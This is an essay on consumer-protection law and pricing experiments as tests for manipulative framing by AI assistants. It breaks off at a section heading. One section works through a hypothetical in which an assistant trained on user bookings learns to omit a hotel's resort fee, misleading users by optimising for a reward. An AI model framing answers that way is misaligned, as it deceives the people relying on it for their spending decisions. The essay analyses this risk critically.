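# Consumer-protection law as a test for manipulative framing by AI assistants

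## The legal tests for misleading presentation, and why they might apply to AI assistants

Consumer-protection law prohibits businesses from misleading the people who buy from them, whether through outright lies or through true statements arranged so that buyers are likely to form a false belief. Regulators have worked out the rules on true but misleading presentation in most detail for prices, especially hidden fees. Many people now ask AI assistants shopping questions, and the answers also put some facts first and leave others out. The rules on prices might therefore offer a way to judge when an assistant's answer is manipulative.

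Suppose a hotel advertises a room at $180 a night, and a hotel across the street charges $210 with everything included. A guest compares the two prices, starts booking the first for one night, and enters a name and card number. The checkout page then adds a mandatory $45 "resort fee", which brings the total to $225. Every figure was accurate, but the guest chose the more expensive room believing it was cheaper.

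This is a case of framing, which means choosing how to present information (its order, emphasis and grouping, and what to leave out) in a way that can change a decision without changing the facts. Sellers commonly frame prices through partitioned pricing or drip pricing. Partitioned pricing splits one price into a base price and separate mandatory charges, as in "$180 + $45 resort fee", which may all be visible from the start. Drip pricing shows a base price first and reveals further charges later in the purchase, as this hotel did. The total price, here $225, is the full amount the buyer must pay, including every mandatory fee that the applicable rule counts. Rules differ on whether to count items such as taxes.

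### Deception and unfairness in US law

In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (in Title 15 of the U.S. Code), which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, enforces it. Deception and unfairness are separate tests, and a practice that meets either one is unlawful.

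Section 5 does not define deception. The FTC (1983) drew a definition from decided cases in a policy statement, issued as a letter to the chairman of a House committee. Two commissioners dissented. Under the statement, what a seller says, leaves out or does is deceptive if it would probably mislead consumers who behave reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

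On the first element, the FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled. It looks at the net impression, meaning what an advertisement or interface conveys as a whole, rather than the literal truth of each statement. The policy statement quotes a court on the need to view "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". One of its examples is a Listerine label that placed the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line about bad breath, colds and sore throats. The FTC found that this placement conveyed that a mouthwash able to kill germs could also cure or prevent colds.

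An omission can mislead in the same way, even if the seller has made no false statement. A dealer who sells a nearly new car at close to list price, without disclosing an earlier use that might have lowered its value, relies on the buyer's ordinary assumption that there was no such use. The FTC considers an omission deceptive only if, without the missing information, a claim or an expectation that buyers reasonably hold would mislead them. It is not enough that the information would have helped. On this reasoning, the agency once declined to require nutrition disclosures in all food advertising, and instead tied the duty to disclose to the nutritional claims an advertisement made.

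The $180 figure, on its own, leads the guest to expect that the room costs $180. The hotel's obvious defence is that the guest saw $225 before paying. The older cases give this defence some support. The FTC once cleared a contest advertisement with a possibly misleading headline because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text that corrected it, and nobody can pay for this room without passing the checkout page. But the FTC also holds that a seller who makes first contact through a deceptive practice may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before the purchase. Its examples include encyclopedia sellers who misrepresented why they had come to the door. The hotel looks more like the encyclopedia sellers than the contest, because by the time the fee appears, the guest has stopped comparing hotels and has spent time on this one.

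The FTC has since settled the point for hotels. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), in effect since 12 May 2025, applies to short-term lodging and live-event tickets. The agency describes drip pricing as a form of bait-and-switch and takes the view that giving the figures piecemeal does not cure the deception. A hotel that displays any price must now display the total price more prominently than its other pricing information. It may still charge and itemize a resort fee, and it may list government charges separately. The rule therefore covers some partitioned prices as well as dripped ones. For example, "$180 + $45 resort fee" violates the rule if the hotel doesn't display the $225 total, even though the guest could add the two figures.

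The second element, the reasonable consumer, means that sellers are not liable for every odd misreading. In the FTC's example, a few people might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a material practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and an interpretation can be reasonable even if especially sophisticated buyers would not share it. A hotel therefore cannot defend itself by showing that frequent travellers expect resort fees. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the practice. It likewise takes doctors' expertise into account when a drug company advertises to them.

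Materiality is easy to show for a fee because the FTC presumes that information about cost is material, though a seller can rebut this with evidence. For other kinds of information, the agency may need proof, such as a reliable survey or evidence that products with the advertised feature sell for more. The FTC also takes consumers' preferences as given, so it does not have to show that they were wise. If guests would have chosen differently had they known about the fee, like the guest who would have taken the $210 room, the omission is material and the FTC considers them injured.

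A practice can be unfair even if it does not create a false belief. Under subsection (n) of Section 5, which Congress added in 1994, the FTC may declare a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The wording follows a 1980 letter in which all five FTC commissioners explained to two senators how they used their power to prohibit unfair practices.

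An extra $45 can count as a substantial injury, because the letter includes small harms to large numbers of people. Whether guests can avoid the harm is more debatable, since each of them can close the page at checkout. The commissioners acknowledged that consumers can in some sense avoid any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test every product, but said such steps may be too expensive to be practical. To compare hotels by total price, a guest would have to go through most of a booking at each one. As for benefits, hotels have argued that separate fees reduce the commissions they pay to booking sites and let them sell services at a discount. But a hotel could keep the separate fee and still show the $225 total first, so those benefits are hard to attribute to the late disclosure.

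The unfairness test has two limits that matter beyond hotels. According to the 1980 letter, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC also cannot condemn conduct simply for being unethical. It had once listed immoral or unscrupulous conduct as a separate criterion, but in the letter it stopped relying on that criterion on its own. Under the U.S. Code, even established public policy may not be the primary basis for a finding of unfairness. A practice that most people would call manipulative is therefore lawful under this test unless someone can show an injury.

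### The European directive and its British successor

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, addresses similar conduct but is structured differently. A general clause prohibits commercial practices that fall short of professional diligence (roughly, the skill and care expected of an honest trader) and materially distort consumers' behaviour or are likely to. More specific articles cover misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices, and an annex lists practices that are always unfair.

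Under these articles, a misleading or aggressive practice is unlawful if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a transactional decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The directive expressly makes this person's typical reaction a matter for the court's judgement, not statistics. The court instead considers the average member of a group if the trader targets that group, or if the practice is likely to affect only a group made vulnerable by age, infirmity or credulity and the trader could have foreseen this. A transactional decision is a consumer's choice about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a contractual right, including a choice to do nothing.

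A misleading action can consist of false information or of an overall presentation that is likely to deceive "even if the information is factually correct". The second form is close to the American idea of net impression. The deception must concern a subject on a broad list that includes the product's main characteristics, the price and how the trader calculates it, and the trader's motives for the practice. A misleading omission leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. Hiding that information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts, as does failing to identify a commercial intent that is not apparent from the context. Courts must allow for the limits of the medium, such as limited space.

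The hotel's fee falls most naturally under omissions. Once an advertisement describes a product and its price in enough detail for someone to buy it, the price including taxes is automatically material, as are extra charges where appropriate. A fee that first appears at checkout is disclosed late, but a court would still have to find that the delay was likely to change the average consumer's decision. That is plausible if there is a $210 room across the street, and less so if every hotel nearby charges the same fee.

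Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence to an extent that significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A practice can be aggressive even if the trader says nothing false. A resort fee on its own would not qualify, but knowingly exploiting a guest's misfortune to close the sale might.

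The European Union's directive allows product placement, brand differentiation and incentives that influence buyers without impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Courts and authorities can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. Two later directives amending it have applied since May 2022 and September 2026, and the European Commission is now reviewing it as part of its work on digital fairness.

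British law keeps this structure. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* replaced regulations from 2008, and its chapter on unfair trading has largely been in force since 6 April 2025. It retains the concepts of misleading actions, misleading omissions, aggressive practices, professional diligence, the average consumer and the transactional decision, and it confirms that a presentation may deceive even if the information in it is true. Its list of practices that are always unfair has 32 entries, according to UK government guidance.

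The Act is stricter on prices than the 2005 directive. A trader who invites a consumer to buy must give the total price, including any unavoidable fees, taxes and charges. Omitting it is unfair even if it would not have changed the average consumer's decision, and the Act treats information as omitted if it comes late or the consumer is unlikely to see it. The Act also treats the average consumer as not knowing what a trader has concealed, even if the consumer might have learned it elsewhere, and it adds "the circumstances they are in" to the factors that can make a group of consumers vulnerable.

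### How an assistant comes to be optimized on user choices

The hotel's managers decided to put the fee on the last page. An AI assistant may present information misleadingly without anyone having decided that it should, because of how developers train these systems.

An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece according to probabilities set in training. The same question can therefore get many differently worded answers, some more likely than others. Developers change the answers by changing those probabilities.

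The developer first collects reactions, for example by showing people two answers and recording which one they prefer, or by logging whether users click a link, buy something or keep talking after reading an answer. It then turns each reaction into a number, called a reward. With ratings, developers often train a second model to predict the score people would give, so they can score far more answers than people could read. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant to give highly rewarded answers more often and poorly rewarded ones less often, and repeats the process. A developer can also select an assistant through an A/B test, which divides users at random between two versions, and keep the version whose users buy more. In either case the assistant is optimized on user choices, meaning that its developer has trained or selected it to increase a measured response such as approval, clicks,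 purchases or time spent.

To see what this can do to wording, suppose that a booking company gives its assistant a reward of 1 when a user books and 0 otherwise. When users ask about the hotel, half of the answers state that the room rate is $180 a night, and half that the room costs $225 a night with the resort fee. Both statements are true. Now suppose that 60 in every 1,000 users book after the first wording and 50 in every 1,000 after the second, so that the average rewards are 0.06 and 0.05. In a common form of this training, the developer maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the strength of the penalty is a number, β. If these are the only two wordings, the best solution is:

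odds of the $180 wording after training = odds before training × exp((0.06 − 0.05) / β)

With β at 0.01, the $180 wording grows from half of the answers to about 73 percent. With β at 0.002, it grows to more than 99 percent. A difference of one booking per hundred users can therefore remove the fee from nearly all the answers, even though no employee wrote or intended a misleading sentence.

Training on user choices does not have to have this effect. If the company deducted reward for cancelled bookings and complaints about fees, training might favor the $225 wording. Users who notice an omission may well rate the answer lower, but they often cannot notice it in time because they rate the answer before reaching the checkout page.

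An assistant whose misleading wording emerged from training, without anyone intending it, can still fall under the law, because intent is not an element of the US deception test and European authorities can act without proving it. But proof of intent makes the FTC's case easier. The agency presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the seller intended to make it. Without that proof, it would have to rely more on its other presumption, which covers sellers who should have known that an ordinary consumer would need the missing information.

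### From a price to an answer

People usually call what they fear from such assistants manipulation, though scholars dispute the term's meaning. A working definition is influence that works by impairing or bypassing a person's own weighing of reasons, whether or not it involves a falsehood. The directive similarly defines distorting consumers' behaviour as using a practice to "appreciably impair" their ability to make an informed decision. In the 1980 letter, the FTC also described its usual target as seller behaviour that creates or exploits an obstacle to free decisions. These laws are narrower than the working definition, however, because they concern products and the people who sell them. An assistant could manipulate someone who asks whether to forgive a brother, even though no purchase is involved.

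Even among cases that involve a purchase, the hotel fee is unusually easy. The missing fact is a number that the hotel knows and every guest has to pay, and the FTC presumes that it matters. The hotel can also fix the omission easily, by showing $225.

Suppose instead that a user asks an assistant which hotel would suit a quiet weekend. The assistant recommends one, describes its garden at length, and mentions the nightclub next door in the last line or not at all. This answer can't be compared with a total, as a partial price can. Any answer of readable length leaves out nearly everything it could have included, and under FTC policy an omission is not deceptive just because the information would have been useful. The recommendation is also an opinion. The FTC generally leaves opinions alone if consumers understand their source and limits. It can act against an opinion that is not honestly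 held, that misrepresents its basis, or that listeners reasonably take as a statement of fact, and it generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to hold an opinion honestly, or whether its users regard it as an expert. It is also an open question whether a test built for prices, where the omitted fact is a number, can judge a free-form answer. That question became a practical one in 2026, when the FTC proposed to treat undisclosed steering of AI answers as deception.

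## Experiments on prices split into parts

The rules on hidden fees are based on the assumption that presentation alone can change what people buy. Researchers have tested this since the late 1990s, usually by offering two groups the same deal but presenting the price differently to each.

### What buyers remember and what they bid

*Divide and Prosper* (Morwitz, Greenleaf and Johnson, 1998) was the first academic study of partitioned pricing. People who saw a price split into parts recalled lower total costs and were more willing to buy than people who saw a single price.

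*The Price does not Include Additional Taxes, Fees, and Surcharges* (Greenleaf, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), a later review by the same three researchers and Edith Shalev, breaks down the recall results from 1998. About 23 percent of the people who saw a split price ignored the surcharge when they recalled the total. Another 22 percent came within 5 percent of the right answer, which suggests that they had done the sum. The remaining 55 percent or so seem to have used a rough rule that counted part of the surcharge. For a room at $180 plus a $45 resort fee, the three groups would recall totals of about $180, about $225 and something in between.

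People might remember a price badly but still be careful when they have to pay it. Hossain and Morgan, in *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, therefore sold real goods to bidders who did not know they were in an experiment. They ran 80 auctions, selling four copies each of ten music CDs and ten Xbox games. Two copies of each title had a minimum price of $4 including shipping. Bidding opened at $4 with free shipping for one copy, and at one cent with $3.99 shipping for the other. The remaining two copies had a minimum of $8 including shipping, which was $2 for one copy and $6 for the other.

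This division should not matter to a careful bidder. Someone who thinks a CD is worth $12 delivered should bid up to $12 if shipping is free and up to $8.01 if it costs $3.99. But with the $4 minimum, the auction with the higher shipping charge brought in more money for 16 of the 20 titles. The difference was about 21 percent for CDs that sold both ways and 2 percent for the games. With the $8 minimum, the games earned more with $6 shipping in all ten pairs, by 11 percent on average. For the CDs at that minimum, each arrangement brought in more money in four pairs, and two titles did not sell at all.

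Hossain and Morgan suggest that bidders keep a separate mental account for shipping and pay less attention to it, until the charge looks unusually high. In their model, a winning bidder's satisfaction is:

u(v − e − p) + α × u(e − s)

Here v is what the delivered item is worth to the bidder, p the winning bid, s the shipping charge and e the shipping charge the bidder expects. The number α is less than 1 because shipping gets less weight, and the function u counts a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If losses count double and α is 0.7, each dollar of shipping below the expected charge counts as 70 cents, and each dollar above it as $1.40. A seller then gains by moving part of the price into shipping, but only up to the usual charge. On eBay at the time, that was $3 to $4 for a new CD and $5 to $6 for a new game, so $6 was ordinary for a game and high for a CD. The model fits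 the results well, though Hossain and Morgan devised it after seeing them.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

A guest might book the room at $180 plus $45 instead of the $210 room across the street for several reasons. The guest may ignore the fee, perhaps taking it for a trivial extra, or may anchor, which means starting from the first or most prominent number and adjusting too little for the rest. The guest may also find adding the fee too much effort, or may know the total and pay it because searching again seems like a nuisance.

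Guests who ignore the fee should remember $180, and those who anchor should remember a figure between $180 and $225. The 1998 recall results include many cases of each. If effort is the problem, people should do better when the sum is easier, and there is evidence that they do. Morwitz and colleagues found that people recalled lower totals and ignored the surcharge more often when it was a percentage of the base price than when it was a dollar amount. In another experiment that Greenleaf and colleagues describe, 49 percent of people estimated a total to within 5 percent when the price had two parts, but only 23 percent did when it had nine.

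In auctions, a minimum price may also raise bids by suggesting to bidders what the item is worth. Häubl and Popkowski Leszczyc (2003) concluded that shipping charges raised the final amount only because bidders underestimated how much they were committing to pay, and not by suggesting a higher value.

If buyers are making any of these errors of arithmetic or attention, showing them the total early should help. Greenleaf and colleagues describe a test of this by the economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft, who added tax-inclusive totals to a supermarket's shelf tags for three weeks. The tax was 7.375 percent, and customers paid it at the till either way. Demand fell by about 8 percent when the tags showed the total. Shoppers generally knew the tax rates, so they seem to have overlooked the tax rather than been unaware of it. Only 18 percent of the people asked could say what they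 would pay to within 25 cents when the tag left out the total, compared with 75 percent when it included the total. In a different experiment, however, Lan Xia and Kent Monroe found that split prices raised people's intention to buy even when the total was also shown.

A guest who is reluctant to restart the search already knows the total, so this guest needs a different kind of help. The fourth explanation is therefore the most relevant to sellers' claim that nobody pays without seeing the full price.

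### Seeing the total and staying anyway

An early study of fees revealed late in a purchase could not settle this. In *How consumers react to partitioned and drip pricing*, Morwitz and Santana asked 327 members of an online panel to choose between a Delta flight at $275.60 and a Spirit flight. Some people saw a Spirit fare of $182, which left out mandatory taxes and fees, and others saw $241.58, which included them. Everyone had to assume they would want a bag and a seat, which raised Spirit's price to at least $337.58, so Delta was always cheaper. More people chose Spirit when they saw the lower fare. But the choice was hypothetical, and Morwitz and Santana left it to future research to test what people would do if they made their final decision after seeing every fee.

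Santana, Dallas and Morwitz, in *Consumer Reactions to Drip Pricing*, took that step in six experiments. In the first, 408 people recruited online chose between a flight at $239 with bags and seat selection included, and a flight at $194 with extra charges for both. A carry-on bag cost $28 each way on the $194 flight, so taking one there and back raised the price to $250. Half the participants saw these charges next to the fares. The other half saw only a note that extra charges might apply, and learned the amounts after picking the $194 flight. Everyone then saw the total and could finish or start again. Participants had a reason to be careful, because they received a bonus of one cent for every dollar they left unspent from a $300 budget.

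The second experiment repeated the choice without the bonus and let people take or refuse any extra. In the third, people chose between two offers for a hotel room, and one participant, drawn at random, received the room they had chosen. In the table, each cell gives the figure for people who saw the fees late, followed by the figure for those who saw them at the start.

| Experiment | Chose the lower base price at first | Started over | Ended with the lower base price | Ended with the more expensive option, given their extras |
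|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, with bonus (408 people) | 54.5% / 11.7% | 25.2% / 6.8% | 36.5% / 10.2% | 24.5% / 7.8% |
| Flights, free choice of extras (397) | 49.3% / 15.3% | 9.0% / 2.6% | 41.8% / 15.3% | 17.9% / 8.7% |
| Hotel (93) | 31.9% / 6.5% | 0% / 0% | 31.9% / 6.5% | 27.7% / 6.5% |

Some people switched once they saw the total, but most did not. In the first experiment, revealing fees late created a gap of about 43 percentage points in initial choices, and the chance to start over reduced it to about 26 points. In the hotel experiment, the chance to start over made no difference because nobody used it. Showing the total before payment therefore removed part of the effect at best.

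Few people in either group started over, and more did so when the fees were shown late. Showing the fees late therefore did not create the reluctance to start over, but it did change which option people had selected when that reluctance set in.

Much of that inertia came from misjudging how long starting over would take and how much switching would save. In the first experiment, people who picked the $194 flight after seeing only the base fares, and then stayed with it, thought starting over would take more than five and a half minutes. It took about 75 seconds for those who did it. The people who stayed also expected to save about $15 by switching, whereas those who switched saved about $26.

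To find out what would get people to start over, Santana and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with 805 participants and reminded some of them of the other airline's base fare when they saw their total. Among people who had seen the fees late and had first picked the cheaper-looking flight, the reminder raised the share who started over from 47 to 63 percent and cut the share who ended up overpaying from 39 to 16 percent. With the reminder, people who saw the fees late, whichever flight they had first picked, made costly mistakes about as rarely as people who had seen the fees at the start. The reminder may have worked by saving people the trouble of looking or by showing them that they could save money, but in either case seeing the total alone had not been enough.

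Two further experiments had less clear results. In one, people who had themselves chosen the flight whose extra fees were shown late rated it 3.48 out of 7, while people who had watched someone else choose it rated it 2.55. This suggests that buyers justify a purchase to themselves after making it. In the other, some participants read in a made-up news article that extra fees differ from company to company. Among people who saw the fees late, reading the article changed what they believed but not which hotel they chose.

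These fees were for optional extras, whereas the FTC's hotel and ticket rule requires a total that includes mandatory fees. The participants were paid volunteers who chose between two offers and knew little about them except the price. But experience may not protect people much. Morwitz and Santana had found an effect only among people who had not flown recently, but when Santana and colleagues checked for this in their first experiment, flying experience made no difference.

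### When splitting a price fails

Splitting a price does not always help the seller. According to Greenleaf and colleagues, the benefit shrinks as the surcharge grows and can turn into a loss. One surcharge raised people's intention to buy more than two surcharges did. On eBay, bidders lowered their bids to make up for high shipping charges when the seller had a poor reputation, but not when the reputation was moderate or good. A large surcharge, a second surcharge and a poor reputation each give a buyer some reason to look harder at what is being added to the price.

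Abraham's 2015 dissertation, *A Multi-Method Examination of Partitioned Pricing*, included a meta-analysis that pooled 149 observations from 43 studies with 12,878 participants. It examined whether the effect of splitting a price depends on how much buyers value what the surcharge pays for, and on how typical it is to charge for that thing separately. Rebecca Hamilton and Joydeep Srivastava had earlier found that buyers mind the price of a surcharge less when it pays for something they value. Hotel guests might therefore mind a separate charge for breakfast less than one for "landscaping", and a regulator can't assume that every split price misleads.

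The largest test of late disclosure in which buyers could easily leave without buying took place in a German cinema's online shop. *To Buy or Not to Buy?* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter, 2020) followed 34,902 customers for almost nine months from April 2017. Tickets for 3D films carried a surcharge of 3 euros, about 40 percent of the usual base price. The shop randomly assigned each customer account to one of three displays. The first showed the full price, the second listed the base price and the surcharge on separate lines, and the third showed only the base price, with a footnote that mentioned a surcharge but not the amount. Every customer saw the full price on the next page, before paying.

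On their first visit for a 3D film, 51 percent of the people who saw the surcharge in a footnote put tickets in their basket, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the full price. But more of the footnote group then left without buying. With later visits for the same showing included, 52 percent of both groups bought tickets. Over the whole period, customers bought equally often whichever display they saw, and listing the two amounts separately made no significant difference at either stage. The researchers estimate that hiding the surcharge would have raised the cinema's online ticket revenue by less than 1.4 percent.

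Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues point to the size of the surcharge and the ease of cancelling as reasons why these customers left when the flight participants stayed, but their design cannot separate the two. Nobody was watching the customers, and booking took only a few screens. Hesitating also carried little risk, whereas on the resale site StubHub, where revealing fees late did increase purchases, an event could sell out while a buyer hesitated. The customers probably also knew roughly what the surcharge would be, since nearly all German cinemas charge a similar amount for 3D. Some may have clicked through to the payment page just to find out the price.

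Disclosure before payment seems to work when buyers can leave easily, know that they can, and don't need to check a competitor first. Ease of leaving cannot be the whole explanation, because leaving took the flight participants little more than a minute. But they believed it would take much longer. They also had to judge whether another seller would be better, and many assumed that it would charge the same fees. A cinema customer only had to decide whether the film was worth the full price.

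### What changed when sellers had to show the total

Experiments usually hold prices fixed, but sellers can change theirs when a law forces them to show the total. Airlines came under such a requirement on 26 January 2012, when the US Department of Transportation began requiring advertised fares to include all mandatory taxes and fees. Before then, airlines and online travel agents could leave out taxes charged per passenger until a later stage of the booking.

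On international flights these taxes averaged about $100, or 16 percent of the ticket price, and they varied by route. *Hidden Baggage* (Bradley and Feldman, 2019) gives the example of 18 round trips between New York and Tel Aviv, with taxes ranging from $89 to $195. One of the two trips with the lowest total price had only the tenth-lowest base fare. A traveller comparing base fares might have picked a trip that cost about $40 more.

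Bradley and Feldman used ticket records from 19 quarters around the change to compare more and less heavily taxed trips between the same cities. If travellers overlook a tax, an airline can add all of it to the price without losing them to a route with lower taxes. Airlines did roughly this before the rule. Afterwards they passed on only about 25 cents of each dollar of tax and absorbed the rest by lowering base fares. Charges that the rule did not affect, such as runway and navigation fees, showed no similar significant change, which makes it more likely that the rule was the cause. Under the new rule, an extra $10 of tax on a trip was associated with 8.4 percent fewer passengers and 4.8 percent less revenue.

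Because the study compares routes, it cannot show whether people flew less overall or whether the average fare fell. Many of the passengers lost on higher-tax routes may have switched to trips with lower taxes, which would have left them better off.

Better attention may not be the only cause, either. *Salient or Not?* (Chuang, 2019) found that passengers on domestic flights after the rule reacted about 1.5 times as strongly to taxes as to other price changes. If passengers had only started to notice the taxes, the two reactions should have been about equal, as they may have been in Bradley and Feldman's international data.

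Showing total prices can also lead some sellers to charge more. Rossi, in *Cleanin It Up*, examined Airbnb's decision to make fees transparent to users in the European Union in January 2019, while users in the United States still saw them only late in the booking. Before the change, homes without a cleaning fee looked expensive next to homes that charged part of their price as a fee. Once European users could see the fees, homes without them looked like better value, and their owners had room to raise prices. Rossi found that the listings that gained most in this comparison did raise their prices relative to the others. European guests could compare homes more easily, but those who would have booked one of these homes anyway paid more.

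The available figures for newer rules are partly forecasts. In *NYC hotel junk fee crackdown will save millions*, Mahoney estimates that New York City's rule on hotel fees will save consumers between $46.4 million and $67.4 million in 2026. The estimate adapts an FTC method and counts only the time people would no longer spend searching for rooms. Mahoney calls it a lower bound because it leaves out gains from stronger competition. Rossi's result is a reason to be cautious about those gains, since sellers who look cheaper under a total-price rule may raise their prices.

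### A changed choice can still be a good one

In the first flight experiment, showing fees late made people spend more. The average price was $248.64 for people who saw the fees late and $241.60 for people who saw them at the start. In the version where people could refuse any extra, those who saw the fees late spent slightly less, $237.11 against $240.37, a difference that could easily be chance. Showing fees late had pushed some people into a bad deal and others into a good one. At least 24 percent of those who saw the fees late in this version chose the $194 flight and did not overpay, because they bought few extras or none.

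In a follow-up by Santana and colleagues, the flight with the lower base fare stayed cheaper for some participants even with the extras. Showing the extras late still moved people towards it, and they were less satisfied with their choice even though they had saved money. Similarly, high shipping charges led the eBay bidders to pay more than they otherwise would have, but most still got a bargain. In the auctions with a $4 minimum, the games sold for $37.47 on average including shipping, whereas Hossain and Morgan had paid about $51 per game at Amazon.

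The flight experiments are good evidence of materiality, which the American deception test requires, because showing fees late changed what people chose. The substantial injury that the unfairness test requires is harder to find in a group whose average spending did not change. It is harder still to find in the cinema experiment, where the footnote brought more people to the payment page without selling more tickets. Those people lost a few clicks, although the FTC's position on deceptive first contact could cover a similar American case.

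The researchers could count costly mistakes only because the choices were simple. The two flights differed in almost nothing but price and fees, so they could tell which one a participant should have picked. If one flight had also left at a better hour, paying $11 more for it might not have been a mistake.

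## StubHub: the 2015 fee experiment and the 2026 settlement

Tickets to the same event differ in quality as well as price, so a buyer who pays more may get a better seat. In August 2015, StubHub, an online marketplace where people resell tickets to concerts and sports games, tested how showing fees late in the purchase affects such choices, in an experiment on several million visitors. In 2026 it agreed to pay $10 million after the FTC accused it of delaying compliance with the new rule on fees.

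### What each group saw

Sellers on StubHub set a list price, and StubHub adds a fee for the buyer. In 2015 the fee was 15 percent of the list price, plus any shipping and handling. Since January 2014, StubHub had included these charges in the first price that visitors saw. From 19 to 31 August 2015 it kept this display for half of its US visitors and showed the other half list prices without fees. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, using StubHub's data.

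StubHub randomly assigned each browser to one of two groups when it first opened an event's page. The upfront group saw full prices and a prominent notice that they included all charges. The late-fee group saw list prices while browsing and learned the total only at checkout, after choosing a ticket, when they could still leave. A ticket with a $100 list price and $15 in fees appeared as $115 to the upfront group and $100 to the late-fee group, but buyers in both groups would pay $115.

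The assignment of users to groups had two faults. For the first half hour, everyone who logged in was put in the late-fee group, and users with one combination of browser and operating system were also more likely to be put there. Blake and colleagues excluded these users, about a third of the site's traffic, but the main results were similar with them included.

### More purchases and better seats

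The table gives the effect of showing fees late over the whole experiment, for all visitors and by how often they had visited StubHub before.

| Late-fee group compared with upfront group | All visitors | No earlier visits | 1–9 earlier visits | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visitor | +20.6% | +21.5% | +21.8% | +15.1% |
| Bought at least once | +14.1% | +15.3% | +13.7% | +10.2% |
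| Share of visitors | 100% | 67% | 27% | 6% |

These are relative changes, because Blake and colleagues kept the actual purchase rates confidential. For example, if 30 in every 1,000 visitors bought a ticket when they saw the fees upfront, about 34 would have bought one when they saw the fees late.

Revenue rose by more than the number of buyers because each buyer also spent 5.4 percent more on average. They bought 2.3 percent fewer seats but paid 5.7 percent more for each one, and they were more likely to choose rows A to D, which are usually the closest to the stage.

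A percentage fee can have this effect because it adds more to expensive tickets. With a 15% fee, a $200 seat costs $115 more than a $100 seat, but the listed prices differ by only $100. Hiding the fee therefore makes every ticket look cheaper and also makes the price difference between seats look smaller. A buyer with a total budget of $100 can afford a ticket listed at about $87. In the late-fee group, this buyer might pick one listed at $100, discover at checkout that it costs $115, and buy it anyway.

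Blake and colleagues estimated how much of the extra revenue came from better seats. Revenue is the number of buyers multiplied by what each one spends, so for small changes the two percentages roughly add up:

14.1% more buyers + 5.4% more per buyer ≈ 19.5% more revenue

The second part is at least about 28 percent of the sum. It could be more because the late-fee group included extra buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing. In Blake and colleagues' model, these buyers choose cheaper tickets, which lowers the average, so people who would have bought a ticket either way must have raised their spending by more than 5.4 percent. We can't tell from the data how much more, but the upper limit is 20.3 percent, the whole increase, which would require the extra buyers to have paid nothing.

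### What buyers did when they saw the fee

StubHub also recorded where people left. On an event's page, 28 percent of the late-fee group clicked on a ticket, compared with 24 percent of the upfront group. At checkout, however, only 19 percent of the late-fee group went on to buy, compared with 33 percent of the upfront group. Since the late-fee group still bought more overall, its members must have reached the checkout page roughly twice as often, counting repeat visits. Many of them seem to have expected no fee or a smaller one.

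In the German cinema experiment, the extra people who clicked through left once they saw the full price, and sales did not change. On StubHub, enough of the extra visitors stayed to raise sales. Blake and colleagues see this as evidence that easy cancellation does not protect online buyers, because leaving StubHub also took only a click. But a StubHub customer who found the price too high could also look for a cheaper seat, which took more work than giving up on a film.

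Fewer than a quarter of the late-fee group went back from checkout to the listings. The tickets these users had first taken to checkout cost 8.3 percent more than those the upfront group took there. The tickets they looked at after going back cost only 0.8 percent more than the upfront group's, so they were correcting for the fee. The listings still left out the fee, so they had to work out each total themselves or click through to checkout again. The late-fee group was 56 percent more likely than the upfront group to look at more than one listing, and twice as likely to look at three or more.

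This extra work may explain why late fees also affected people who had visited StubHub ten or more times. They probably knew a fee was coming, but that doesn't make it easy to compare a dozen seats. The effect on them was smaller, but this is only weak evidence of learning, because frequent visitors may differ from other people in other ways, such as income.

Later purchases also give reason to doubt that people learned much. On 1 September 2015, StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase to all users. Blake and colleagues followed people who had bought tickets during the experiment and found that, over the next three months, those who had already bought tickets with fees shown late spent about as much per purchase as those who had not.

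Sellers adjusted to the new display too. The share of new or revised listings with a price ending in .00 or .99 rose by about five percentage points, presumably because buyers now saw the list price first. Sellers also offered relatively more seats near the front. Blake and colleagues put the shift from row B to row A at 3.7 percent, whereas an earlier version of *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2018) gave 15 percent. Both figures are less reliable than the results for buyers because they compare periods before and after the switch, when the site was selling tickets to different events.

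The 2018 version also looked at Google searches for two competitors, Ticketmaster and SeatGeek, and found no significant drop after StubHub's switch. StubHub's extra sales may therefore have come mostly from people who would otherwise have bought nothing, though searches are a crude measure of sales.

An earlier StubHub experiment, from 2012, gives some support to the 2015 results for buyers. At the time, StubHub showed fees late by default, and it randomly chose 33 of 99 Major League Soccer games to show them upfront. People were about 12 percent less likely to buy tickets to those games, although a difference of that size could arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Because everyone saw the same display for a given game, the 2012 experiment avoided two problems with the 2015 one. In 2015, someone who switched from a phone to a laptop could end up in both groups, and quick purchases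 by one group could use up tickets that the other group would have bought.

### How far the experiment meets the legal tests

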